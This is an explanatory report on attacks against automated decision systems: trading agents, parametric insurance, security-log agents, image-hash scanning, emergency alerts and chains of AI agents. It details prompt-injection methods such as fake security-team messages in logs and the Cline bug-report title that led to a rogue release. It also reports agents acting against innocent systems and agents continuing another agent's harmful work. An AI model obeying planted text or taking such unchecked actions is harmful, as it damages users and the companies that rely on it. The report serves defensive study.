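The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends heavily on how easily the market can absorb a sale. In the simulation, selling about $12 million over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, which the researchers compare to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is only about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those agents would all have to own the same stock, with combined holdings of about $45 million. If a typical customer's agent had $3,000 in the stock, it would take ten such accounts to match one simulated agent. A small company popular with agents' owners is therefore a much more plausible target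 than Apple or Microsoft.

Mixing the three models hardly helped, because all of them sold on the headline. Having agents make decisions at different intervals helped much more. With that change, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Giving agents different investment styles also helped, since those told to act as long-term or value investors often kept their shares. But the five styles included momentum trading, which follows price movements, so even Luna agents sold as prices fell, and 400 of them turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run.

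Having the agents decide more often could deepen the crash. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the larger sale lowered the price by 35.9%, compared with 17.3% when they decided every 240 seconds. The faster agents had more chances to sell while the price was falling.

The simulation's informed traders are harder to assess. They represent all human investors and other programs, and they always know that the stock is worth $100. Real people may hesitate until they know whether a headline is false, as some traders did after the AP hoax of 2013, and their hesitation would make the crash deeper than in the simulation. But a sudden drop in price might also attract more buyers than the simulation allows, and a quick denial would bring them in sooner.

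Researchers also can't fill this gap by adding more language models to play the human traders. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that these agents varied less than people, relied more on a stock's underlying value and didn't produce the large price bubbles that people do.

The simulated owners never have to approve a sale, whereas Robinhood's customers do by default. Even customers who believed the false headline would probably respond at different times, some within seconds and others after hours. Approval could help prevent a crash by spreading out the orders, even if it didn't stop any customer from making a bad sale.

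## Can manipulated data make an insurer pay automatically?

An insurance payment can depend on a few instruments or even a single one, whereas crashing a stock takes hundreds of trading agents selling together. In 2016 and 2017, ranchers in Colorado exploited this by blocking rain gauges with cake pans and silicone. They collected about $3 million from a federal crop insurance programme that pays when measured rainfall is low. The fraud did not involve AI. Insurers also report a growing number of doctored photographs and documents, but none appears to have published a case in which software approved and paid a fake claim before a person reviewed it.

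### Two kinds of automatic payment

In automated claims handling, the customer sends photographs, invoices or, in health insurance, billing codes (standard codes for diagnoses and treatments). A model estimates the cost and scores the claim for signs of fraud. The system then applies a rule to these results. For example, it might pay at once if the estimate is under $2,000 and the fraud score is low, and otherwise send the claim to an employee. An attacker who learns the limit can keep each false claim just below it.

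Parametric insurance pays out when a measurement named in the policy, such as the wind speed at a certain weather station, crosses a threshold. Nobody assesses the damage, so the customer gets the money quickly and the insurer saves the cost of an inspection. But the payment doesn't depend on a loss. Under the programme that the ranchers defrauded, a farmer gets paid for low rainfall even if the grass grew reasonably well (The Colorado Sun, 2024). An undamaged field, which would expose the fraud in an ordinary claim, therefore doesn't affect the payment.

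### Why a threshold rewards a small change

Suppose a policy pays $500,000 if the wind at one station reaches 150 km/h, and nothing otherwise. If a storm peaks at 147 km/h, raising the reading by 3 km/h, or about 2%, triggers the full payment. A larger increase would not raise the payment, so the attacker has no reason to risk a conspicuous change. Anyone who would have to pay has the opposite incentive, since lowering a true reading of 150 km/h to 149 km/h saves $500,000.

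A graded policy pays more as the wind gets stronger. For example, it might pay nothing up to 130 km/h and the full sum from 170 km/h, with this rule in between:

payment = $12,500 × (wind speed − 130)

The true reading of 147 km/h now pays $212,500 and a forged reading of 150 km/h pays $250,000, so adding the same 3 km/h gains the attacker only $37,500. To get the full $500,000, he would have to add 23 km/h, which is much easier to notice.

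But grading the payments mainly defeats an attacker who can watch the reading and step in when it is close to the threshold. An attacker who has to tamper in advance gains about as much under either policy. If the storm's true peak is equally likely to fall anywhere between 130 and 170 km/h, adding 3 km/h to the reading changes the all-or-nothing payment only 7.5% of the time, for an average gain of $37,500. Under the graded policy, the attacker almost always gains something, and the average gain is about $36,000.

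Using several gauges makes the attack harder, but how much harder depends on how the policy combines their readings. Suppose three gauges read 146, 147 and 148 km/h.

| Payment rule | Smallest change that works | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One gauge (147), all or nothing | Raise it by 3 km/h | $500,000 |
| One gauge (147), graded | Raise it by 3 km/h | $37,500 |
| Average of three, all or nothing | Raise one gauge by 9 km/h | $500,000 |
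| Middle reading of three, all or nothing | Raise two gauges, by 2 and 3 km/h | $500,000 |

If the payment depends on the average, one gauge can trigger it with a high enough reading. If it depends on the middle reading, one false gauge can't trigger it in this example, because the middle reading can rise only to 148. This protection fails if an attacker can change more than one gauge's data at once, for example by breaking into a computer that all three gauges send their data through.

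How much data an attacker must falsify also depends on the period the policy measures. An attacker can trigger a rule based on a day's highest reading with a few minutes of false data, but would have to hide the rain from many storms to trigger one based on low total rainfall over two months.

### The Colorado rain gauges

The ranchers' fraud is a confirmed attack on a parametric policy. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado (*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*), Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers pleaded guilty to taking part in a conspiracy that ran from July 2016 to June 2017. The conspirators covered rain gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain.

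The insurance programme divides the region into 17-by-17-mile squares, each with at least four weather stations. A farmer picks two months and a breaking point, such as 80% of the usual rainfall, and gets paid if the measured rainfall is at or below that level. The terms made the fraud cheap. According to The Colorado Sun, coverage with a potential payout of $2,000 cost about $200, and the government paid roughly half of that. The farmer's share was not due until the end of the season, when he could pay it out of the insurance money.

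Having several stations in each square did not protect the programme, because the gauges were unguarded and the conspirators divided them among themselves. One farmhand had his own sector of gauges to cover just before rainstorms. More than a dozen repair tickets came in between February and April 2017, and by the end of June the group had collected about $3 million.

People had noticed problems before then. A crew found cut wires on New Year's Day, and weather staff were puzzled by storms that left no rain in the gauges. Investigators from the US Department of Agriculture, who had seen warning signs in the insurance data, contacted the weather service early in 2017. But the local director, Jennifer Stark, said she and her staff had not suspected that people were doing this. The payments apparently went out anyway, because the policy depended only on the recorded rainfall and nobody had yet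 corrected the record.

Other farmers in the same squares may have received money without knowing why, because in parametric insurance one false measurement can trigger payments on every policy tied to it. This makes the fraud more expensive for the insurer and hides the culprit among innocent customers.

The two men agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims. The Colorado Sun at one point calls the combined $6.6 million bogus payouts, which overstates the proven fraud. Esch went to prison for two months and Jagers for six. The farmhand told investigators that the tampering dated back to at least 2010, but he had also extorted money from Esch. Prosecutors could not pursue the earlier years because of the time limits for bringing charges.

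### Other measurements that people have attacked for money

Weather bets aren't insurance, but they also pay out based on a measurement. In April 2026, someone may have tampered with a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. The prediction market Polymarket used its readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and begun to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly, as it would if something heated the air around the sensor. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature.

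A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Euronews (2026) reported that other sources showed different temperatures at the time, and that a user made almost €30,000 by betting on more than 21°C when the consensus was 18°C. The second jump was probably on 15 April, not 19 April as Euronews reported, because 19 April was the day Polymarket switched to another airport's data. The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual volume.

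Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. That makes the suspicion serious, but no public finding appears to have confirmed who or what caused the jumps. An online rumour that someone used a hair dryer is unverified.

Ruben Hallali, one of the people who reported the false temperature readings, runs a firm that certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport, which he said is why he spotted the problem so quickly. There is no report that the readings triggered an insurance payment. But if someone was willing to tamper with an airport's instruments for $20,000 or $30,000, a $500,000 policy should be at least as tempting. The main deterrent is that a fraudster has to hold a policy in advance, which gives investigators a list of policyholders to check.

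Polymarket responded by switching to a station at Le Bourget airport, which is not necessarily harder for attackers to reach. Its competitor Kalshi announced in August that it would settle some weather bets with data from The Weather Company. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reported that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category was on pace for $1.1 billion a year. A professional data supplier may help, but the protection depends on how many independent instruments contribute to each figure and whether anyone compares their readings before the bets pay out.

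An attacker can exploit an automatic blockchain contract without physical access to a measuring instrument, as the forged price update on Hydration showed. A parametric policy written as such a contract would have the same weakness if it accepted a single data feed. However, the Hydration case involved a loan, and there seems to be no confirmed theft of this kind from a parametric insurer.

### Fabricated storms in AI weather forecasts

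Tampering can also be far subtler than blocking a gauge. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) presents an attack on the type of model behind GenCast, Google's AI weather forecaster. GenCast predicts the weather one step at a time, feeding each prediction into the next. At each step, it gradually turns random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere. The attack slightly alters the weather observations given to the model so that it forecasts an event the attacker wants.

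The researchers fabricated forecasts of hurricanes, heat waves and intense rainfall by changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. They compare this to tampering with the data from one of the nearly one hundred satellites used in modern weather forecasting. The changes were statistically indistinguishable from natural noise, so a check for implausible values would probably miss them. Having many data sources also doesn't help much if a forecast can depend so heavily on a few of them.

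This research attack on a forecasting model is weak evidence about insurance. Few fraudsters could alter a satellite's data, and a policy that pays on measured wind or rain would not pay because of a forecast. The attack would matter more for a scheme that pays on a forecast, such as a relief fund that releases money before a storm arrives.

### Fabricated photographs and documents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019), Finlayson and colleagues argued that medical billing was a likely early target for attacks on machine learning, because health care providers already chose billing codes with payment in mind and insurers were using software to check them. In one hypothetical example, submitting a different set of codes for the same patient turned a refusal into an approval.

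The frauds insurers have described since then are cruder. *The White Lie Effect*, by the British insurer Admiral, lists a designer watch that an AI filter had made to look damaged, photographs of broken luggage taken from the internet, and a damaged car that appeared in two claims with different number plates. Admiral calls many of these images amateurish. *How to tackle increasing AI fraud in insurance using blockchain* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a man in the Netherlands who backed several travel claims in early 2025 with fabricated invoices, discharge summaries and stamped doctor's notes. None of these cases involved the calculated changes that worried Finlayson and colleagues, but they concern motor, home and travel insurance, so they don't test the prediction about medical billing.

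Insurers publish totals for fraud of all kinds, but not for AI fakes.

| Source | Period | Fraud detected | What it says about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of British Insurers | 2024 | 98,400 claims worth £1.16 billion | No separate count |
| Aviva | 2025 | More than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million | Growing number of AI-made images, no count |
| Admiral | 2025 | £86.8 million, up 71% in a year | AI increasingly used, no count |

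The association's totals come from Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). Aviva (2026) says AI-made images are appearing particularly in motor claims, where people use them to invent accident scenes and damage. Admiral attributes its 71% increase partly to better detection, so the figure doesn't show how much fraud, or AI fraud in particular, has grown.

VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a vendor's review of 18 national markets, found no published measurement of how many claim photographs are AI-generated or manipulated. It could not trace the popular figure of 20% to 30% of claims to any data. Another statistic, a 300% rise in "deepfake" claims, began as a report by Allianz UK about ordinary photo-editing apps. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, a survey from the winter of 2025–26, 98% of insurers agreed that AI editing tools were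 fuelling a rise in digital media fraud. This figure measures insurers' opinions, and Verisk sells tools for detecting such fraud.

VentaVid reports that US insurers used photographs to estimate the cost of 26.4% of repairable motor claims in 2025. Allstate was already assessing about half of all drivable cars this way in 2017. The change cut its handling time from between five and seven days to 24 hours and replaced more than 500 field adjusters. Adjusters visited cars to estimate the cost, but the visit also let them check that the damage was real, on that car and in that place. These figures show how often photographs replaced a visit. Insurers don't seem to publish how often software pays without an employee's approval.

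Software that looks only for AI-generated images would miss much of the fraud. Zurich's British fraud team described people who take a photograph of a written-off car from a salvage website and change the number plate. The damage is real, but it is to someone else's car. Provenance therefore matters here, as it does with false news, because the insurer needs to know when and where the picture was taken and which car it shows. A Norwegian insurer caught an AI-generated picture of a pair of glasses with three arms, but known cases like this make AI fakes seem easier to spot than they are, because insurers can publicise only the ones they catch.

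The best public measurement concerns reused photographs. In 2023 Verisk found 1,967 duplicates among 768,000 claim images, or 0.26%. They were linked to 1,475 claims on which insurers had paid about $5.3 million. Some duplicates may have been innocent, and Verisk did not publish how it chose the sample. In a separate case, an appraiser used the same photograph in 170 claims over two years, and insurers paid more than $1 million. A person presumably handled at least some of those claims, but someone who sees one claim at a time cannot tell that a photograph has been used before.

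## How can attackers exploit automatic alarms and responses?

An attacker can set off an alarm so that the response does harm, stop an alarm from going off during a real attack, or cause so many false alarms that people ignore the system or switch it off. In experiments with older language models, text planted in computer logs led the models to propose harmful repairs in 90% of trials and to label up to 68% of recorded attacks as harmless. The confirmed real cases are cruder. In November 2025, for example, hijackers played emergency alert tones on two US radio stations.

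### Why most alarms are false

Real attacks are rare, so even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company checks a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. Its detector catches all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless events. Then

share of alarms that are real = 10 / (10 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 10 / 1,010 ≈ 1%

If a firewall blocked the sender after every alarm, it would stop ten attackers and about 1,000 legitimate users a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless event in 100,000.

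People who forget how rare attacks are will trust alarms far too much, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that this makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. Course slides from UBC (2012) list his assumptions: a million records a day, one or two intrusions that leave about ten records each, and a single security officer. With 20 hostile records among the million, one false alarm per 100,000 records would still make a third of the alarms false.

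An attacker can make the problem worse by sending traffic that looks hostile. The table assumes that staff have time to examine 100 randomly chosen alarms a day and that each false alarm points to a different legitimate user.

| False alarms the attacker adds per day | Share of alarms that are real | Chance that staff examine a given attack | Legitimate users blocked if blocking is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
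| 0 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5,000 |
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10,000 |

An attacker who sets off a flood of false alarms can hide a real attack if people review the alarms, or shut out customers if a firewall acts on them automatically. Security teams usually investigate the most severe alarms first rather than picking at random, which helps unless the attacker can imitate severe ones. The company might also respond to the flood by making its detector less sensitive or turning off the automatic blocking, and either change would help an intruder.

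*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, though a real intruder can use that time.

### When the response does the harm

The oldest version of this attack needs no AI. NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems*, a US government guide from 2001 that is no longer in force, explains that these systems typically can't identify the person behind an attack. They block the internet address it appears to come from, but the sender of some kinds of traffic can forge the return address. Network Computing, a trade magazine, described a hypothetical attacker forging several thousand hostile-looking packets, using every address that belonged to the internet provider AOL. A defence that blocked each apparent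 sender would then cut off AOL's customers. A defence can prevent this by blocking only senders that have completed a two-way connection, because a forger doesn't normally receive the replies needed to complete one.

The most aggressive response is to attack the intruder's computer. NIST recommended human control for this response because false addresses made a counterattack likely to hit innocent people. It called gathering more information the most harmless response and sometimes the most productive.

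Companies can reduce false alarms by planting decoys, such as a fake password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In *Optional Traps* (2026), when a program triggered a decoy alert, the system cut it off within a few hundred milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene. A legitimate program on the same system kept its access. In another run, a legitimate AI agent used the decoy, which looked like a leaked password, instead of its own password, and the system cut it off too. The agent ran on a very small model, so this may happen less often with larger ones. But it contradicts the assumption that only intruders use decoys, and the paper recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse.

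Language models can also act too quickly when they control the response themselves. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models each investigate 40 simulated intrusions. The models could isolate a computer, block a website or reset a user's account while the intruder kept advancing. Some of the evidence contained planted text.

| Model | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Average step of the first action (out of 15) | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target | Success rate of planted text tailored to the incident |
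|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% | 20% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly, but they often also acted against innocent computers, websites or users. Most of these wrong actions probably had causes other than planted text, because planted text succeeded much less often than the models made mistakes. Crude planted orders succeeded at most 7% of the time.

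Barnes did not test human experts, so the results can't show whether people would have done better. Because every simulated incident contained a real intrusion, the results also don't show how often these models would act when nothing is wrong, which matters most for a company where 99% of alarms are false.

### False diagnoses in the logs

Outsiders can get text into a company's logs, because software often records a failed request along with the text the user sent. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues used this in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* to mislead agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. These agents rely on telemetry, which is logs and other automatic records of how a system is running.

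The simulated attacker sent requests that failed, and the errors set off the alert that started the agent. The text of the requests gave a plausible but wrong reason for the errors and suggested a repair that would weaken security, such as returning to an old program version with a known flaw.

The researchers combined three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, and ran each combination five times. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, which more often identified the log entries as nonsensical. The researchers also tried ten ordinary prompt injections on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In just over half of the runs with these injections, the agent identified the text as malicious. Wang and Saxena found the same pattern in trading agents,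 which were misled by false news far more often than they followed planted orders.

Pasquini and colleagues counted the repairs that agents proposed, so an engineer at a real company might still refuse one. But the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the software in use. An engineer who read only the agent's report would see a recommendation that looked well researched, and would have to open the logs to find the odd entry behind it.

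A simple defence stopped all of these attacks. Before the agent reads the telemetry, a program finds any text that an outsider could have written and replaces it with a neutral label such as "User#12". The agents worked about as well without that text, because they rarely need a user's exact words to find a fault. A trading agent couldn't use this defence, because it needs the content of the news. The defence also covers only the places where its developers know outsiders can write, so an attacker who finds another can get through.

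### Hiding a real attack

Planted text can also suppress an alarm. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gave GPT-4o-mini 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks. They added text to each of these, in a field that a real attacker could fill in. They then asked the model to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

A plain order to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. When the model had no protection, a message that claimed to come from the security team got 68% of attacks labelled harmless. Text that imitated the log's formatting and then gave a false verdict corrupted 96% of summaries. The corrupted summaries mostly left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

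Pandey and Bhujang report that their best defence reduced the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes kinds of text that almost never worked, but a real attacker would choose the kind that works best. The table therefore shows the success rate of the most effective of the four kinds for each task.

| Defence | Attack labelled as harmless | Summary corrupted | Model advised against acting | Average of all four kinds and three tasks |
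|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Telling the model that log text is only data | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| The same, with a filter for suspicious words | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| The same as the second row, with a fixed list of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The fixed list of answers has the best average, but for labelling, the most effective attack succeeded about twice as often against it as against the simple warning. These results come from one small, older model and artificial logs. In this design a person reads the model's output, which helps only if the output gives them a reason to look at the log.

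*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) demonstrates the same weakness in police work. A text file on a seized disk led an AI investigator to describe incriminating pictures as harmless. In the scenario, a human examiner reviews the AI's answer but doesn't look closely at the files.

In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the damage a misled model can do. Their model can only choose from six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or stopping a program, and can't write its own commands. Another program checks that the address has the right format, but a correctly formatted address may still belong to a customer.

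They also had a language model screen the log text. This raised detection of planted text from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries, the same false-alarm rate as in the calculation above. The median delay rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds, and the researchers recommend running the system with a delay or with human approval. Their planted texts came mostly from general collections of harmful requests, so the test provides little evidence about whether the screening catches false diagnoses. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, false diagnoses got past commercial filters from Microsoft and Meta.

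### Forged image matches

Some services compare users' pictures with a database of prohibited material, such as images of child sexual abuse. To recognise edited copies, they use a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. A picture counts as a match if

distance between its code and a code in the database ≤ T

A higher threshold T catches more edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) studied how to suppress the alarm by altering a prohibited picture until it no longer matches.

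An attacker can also alter an innocent picture until it does match. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), anonymous people made such pictures for Apple's NeuralHash within 48 hours of its code being published. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) notes that researchers had also forged matches for PDQ and for Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) warns that a government or organisation controlling a scanning system could spread altered pictures on social media, and the system would flag people who had downloaded enough of them. The paper suggests a second check on the company's own servers, using a different hash that attackers can't examine.

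A human reviewer should be more useful here than with logs, because anyone who opens the picture can see that it is harmless. Apple's 2021 plan, which it later dropped, included such a review before any report to the authorities. A flood of forged matches could still overwhelm the reviewers. There seems to be no confirmed case of a forged match causing a false report.

### Emergency alerts with and without a person

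On 23 November 2025, listeners to the Houston sports station KFNC heard racist audio during a live American football game. Media Confidential (2025), a radio-industry blog, reports that hackers broke into KFNC and WRIQ, a Virginia public radio station, within three days and played fake emergency tones and a racist song on both. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, blamed poorly secured devices made by Barix, which carry sound from the studio to the transmitter. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* explains that the attackers changed the devices' settings to play their own audio.

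The hackers therefore hijacked the stations' audio, and there is no sign that they broke into the national Emergency Alert System. In a law firm's summary, *FCC Alerts Broadcasters of Cybersecurity Threat*, Avett and Sharbaugh (2025) describe the tones as "actual or simulated". The difference matters because a genuine alert begins with coded tones that can make other stations rebroadcast it automatically, though this does not appear to have happened.

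Both stations were relying on backup equipment. KFNC was using its backup transmitter site, and Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reports that a power outage had damaged transmission equipment the day before. At WRIQ, the backup audio went on air automatically when the system detected silence, and nobody checked it first. An employee who listened to it would have noticed the problem at once, but the station would have stayed silent in the meantime, which the backup was meant to prevent.

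In Hawaii, by contrast, a person received the signal and sent the alert. At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, during a drill, the state's emergency agency warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile and said it was not a drill. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, found that the officer who sent the alert had missed or misunderstood the instructions saying it was a drill, and believed the threat was real. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert.

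The officer did not stop the false alert because the officer believed the message too. A second officer would have helped only if they had known about the drill or checked with someone who did. People were also slow to undo the mistake. According to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, the employee did not respond when told to cancel the alert, and a colleague had to take over the computer. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* says the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. The agency later prepared a template for corrections so staff would not have to write one during an emergency.

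## How far does a manipulated output travel through a chain of software agents?

A manipulated output can travel through a chain of agents if each one acts on the previous one's output without checking it. This probably happened to Cline, an AI coding tool, in February 2026. The title of a public bug report misled an AI agent, and the effects spread to the system that publishes Cline's software. Someone later released an unauthorised version, which was downloaded about 4,000 times. In tests, planted text has spread through eight AI assistants in a row, though it often stops spreading sooner and some models refuse to pass it on.

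### How agents hand work to each other

An agent can send another agent a message, save a file for it to open later, or write to a memory that both read. It can also call a tool, whose result becomes part of an agent's next input. In software development, an agent's files may go into an automated build, which turns source code into a finished program and sometimes publishes it.

Planted text can sit in files and memories for weeks before it has any effect. Some agents load certain files at the start of every session as part of the model's standing instructions. *AgentWorm* (2026) points out that the model then treats anything in such a file as authoritative, without checking where it came from. For this reason, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) argues that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one, the reverse of the usual assumption in computer security.

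Agents can also share information through unplanned channels. OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside investigation cited by Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) counted about 1,200 participants on the board, and it is still unclear how the agents found it. The incident prompted the researchers to examine public software for testing agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. With one program's default settings, they passed data between two test environments that looked separate.

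### How a stranger's text becomes a colleague's report

Suppose a stranger emails a company and claims that its finance department has approved a $900 refund. A support agent that can't move money summarises the email as "refund of $900 approved" and passes the summary to a payment agent that can. The payment agent receives only the summary, from a system that its operator told it to trust. Nothing in the summary shows that a stranger wrote the email or that the approval was only a claim.

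Triedman and colleagues showed in 2025 that a similar hand-over can end with hostile code running on the user's machine. Trail of Bits rebuilt their set-up with Google's kit for developing agents in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025). In this set-up, an orchestrator agent assigns tasks to one agent that reads web pages and another that runs code. The attacker controls only a web page. The web agent reads it and reports back, and the report leads the orchestrator to give the code agent a harmful task.

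Triedman and colleagues tested several published frameworks and found that the attack could work even when the individual agents resisted planted instructions and refused harmful requests. This is probably because no agent receives the attack in a form it would refuse. The code agent, for example, gets an ordinary assignment from its own orchestrator. Testing each agent separately would therefore miss the problem, as it might have with Grok and Bankrbot.

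Wu and colleagues measured how much an inherited task changes an agent's behaviour. They built 20 scenarios in which an agent could do something forbidden, and tried three versions of each on four models:

- On a normal task, the agents did harm in 0% to 5% of cases.
- When a user asked for the harmful action directly, many agents refused.
- When the agents inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work and an instruction to continue, they did harm in 40% to 95% of cases. This was 5 to 45 percentage points more than after the direct request.

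The harmful work came from a model that the researchers had altered to misbehave, and they inserted it as if it were the agent's own earlier activity. An ordinary message from another agent would probably influence the agent less. With only 20 scenarios, a five-point difference may come from a single scenario. But the larger gaps are hard to dismiss, and they suggest that an agent's refusal of a direct request is a poor predictor of what it will do with another agent's unfinished work.

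### The Cline release of February 2026

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report, and the report's title went straight into the model's instructions.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to bug reports, but not change the code or publish anything. But the agent shared a cache, files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. That job held publishing tokens, secret codes that let anyone who has them release new versions. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* that these tokens could also publish the ordinary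 version.

The table shows how each link could do something that the previous one could not.

| Link | What it could do | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a GitHub account | File a bug report | The report's title |
| Sorting agent | Run commands on a temporary machine | Files in the shared cache |
| Nightly release job | Publish new versions | A publishing token |
| Anyone with the token | Publish Cline's command-line program | Version 2.3.0 |
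| A developer's computer | Run the program's installation script | A second program that nobody had asked for |

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times, but received only a ticket number. Meanwhile, someone else found the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January whose title contained planted instructions. The unknown sender had apparently taken them from a public copy of Cline's project where Khan was testing the flaw. The sender closed the report about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error".

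Khan went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service developers use to install the command-line program. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working tokens. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a genuine open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 am and marked the bad one as withdrawn seven minutes later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours (*Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*).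 Cline's code editor extensions, which have millions of installations, were not affected.

The advisory rates the severity low, and a researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and its background service didn't start. Bargury objected that such an incident is as severe as any. The damage was small because the attacker chose a harmless program, but the same access would have allowed a harmful one.

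SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly proved how the attacker got the token. Khan called the sorting agent the most obvious way in but wasn't certain. The circumstantial evidence for this route is strong, though. The bug report of 28 January targeted this flaw, and three days later the nightly job began to fail in an unusual way, with traces that matched a cache-tampering tool.

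Cline told Khan that its ordinary releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token could publish to npm directly without that approval. According to StepSecurity, the legitimate releases carried a signed record of where they had been built. Version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no such record, but npm still distributed it.

### How far a hidden error spreads

The Cline attack needed someone to study the project's permissions and plan each step, but an ordinary wrong value can spread without a plan because later agents use it. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread by placing one error early in a chain and counting how many later stages it corrupted, a number the paper calls the cascade radius.

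Each chain was a series of arithmetic steps, so the researchers could check every answer. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the result of the previous one. The researchers did 750 runs, with chains of three to seven stages. Some errors were obvious, such as a failed tool, while others were hidden: a false value in the shared context, two conflicting results, an action taken too early or an unclear instruction.

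| Stages in the chain | Average cascade radius of hidden errors | Highest possible | Cascade radius of tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.63 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.67 | 5 | 0 |

Hidden errors corrupted 91% to 93% of the stages they could reach, whatever the length of the chain. The radius therefore grew because longer chains had more stages to corrupt, not because errors spread more easily in them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test's design partly causes this growth, since each sum depends on the one before. A chain of agents that write summaries might lose or weaken an error.

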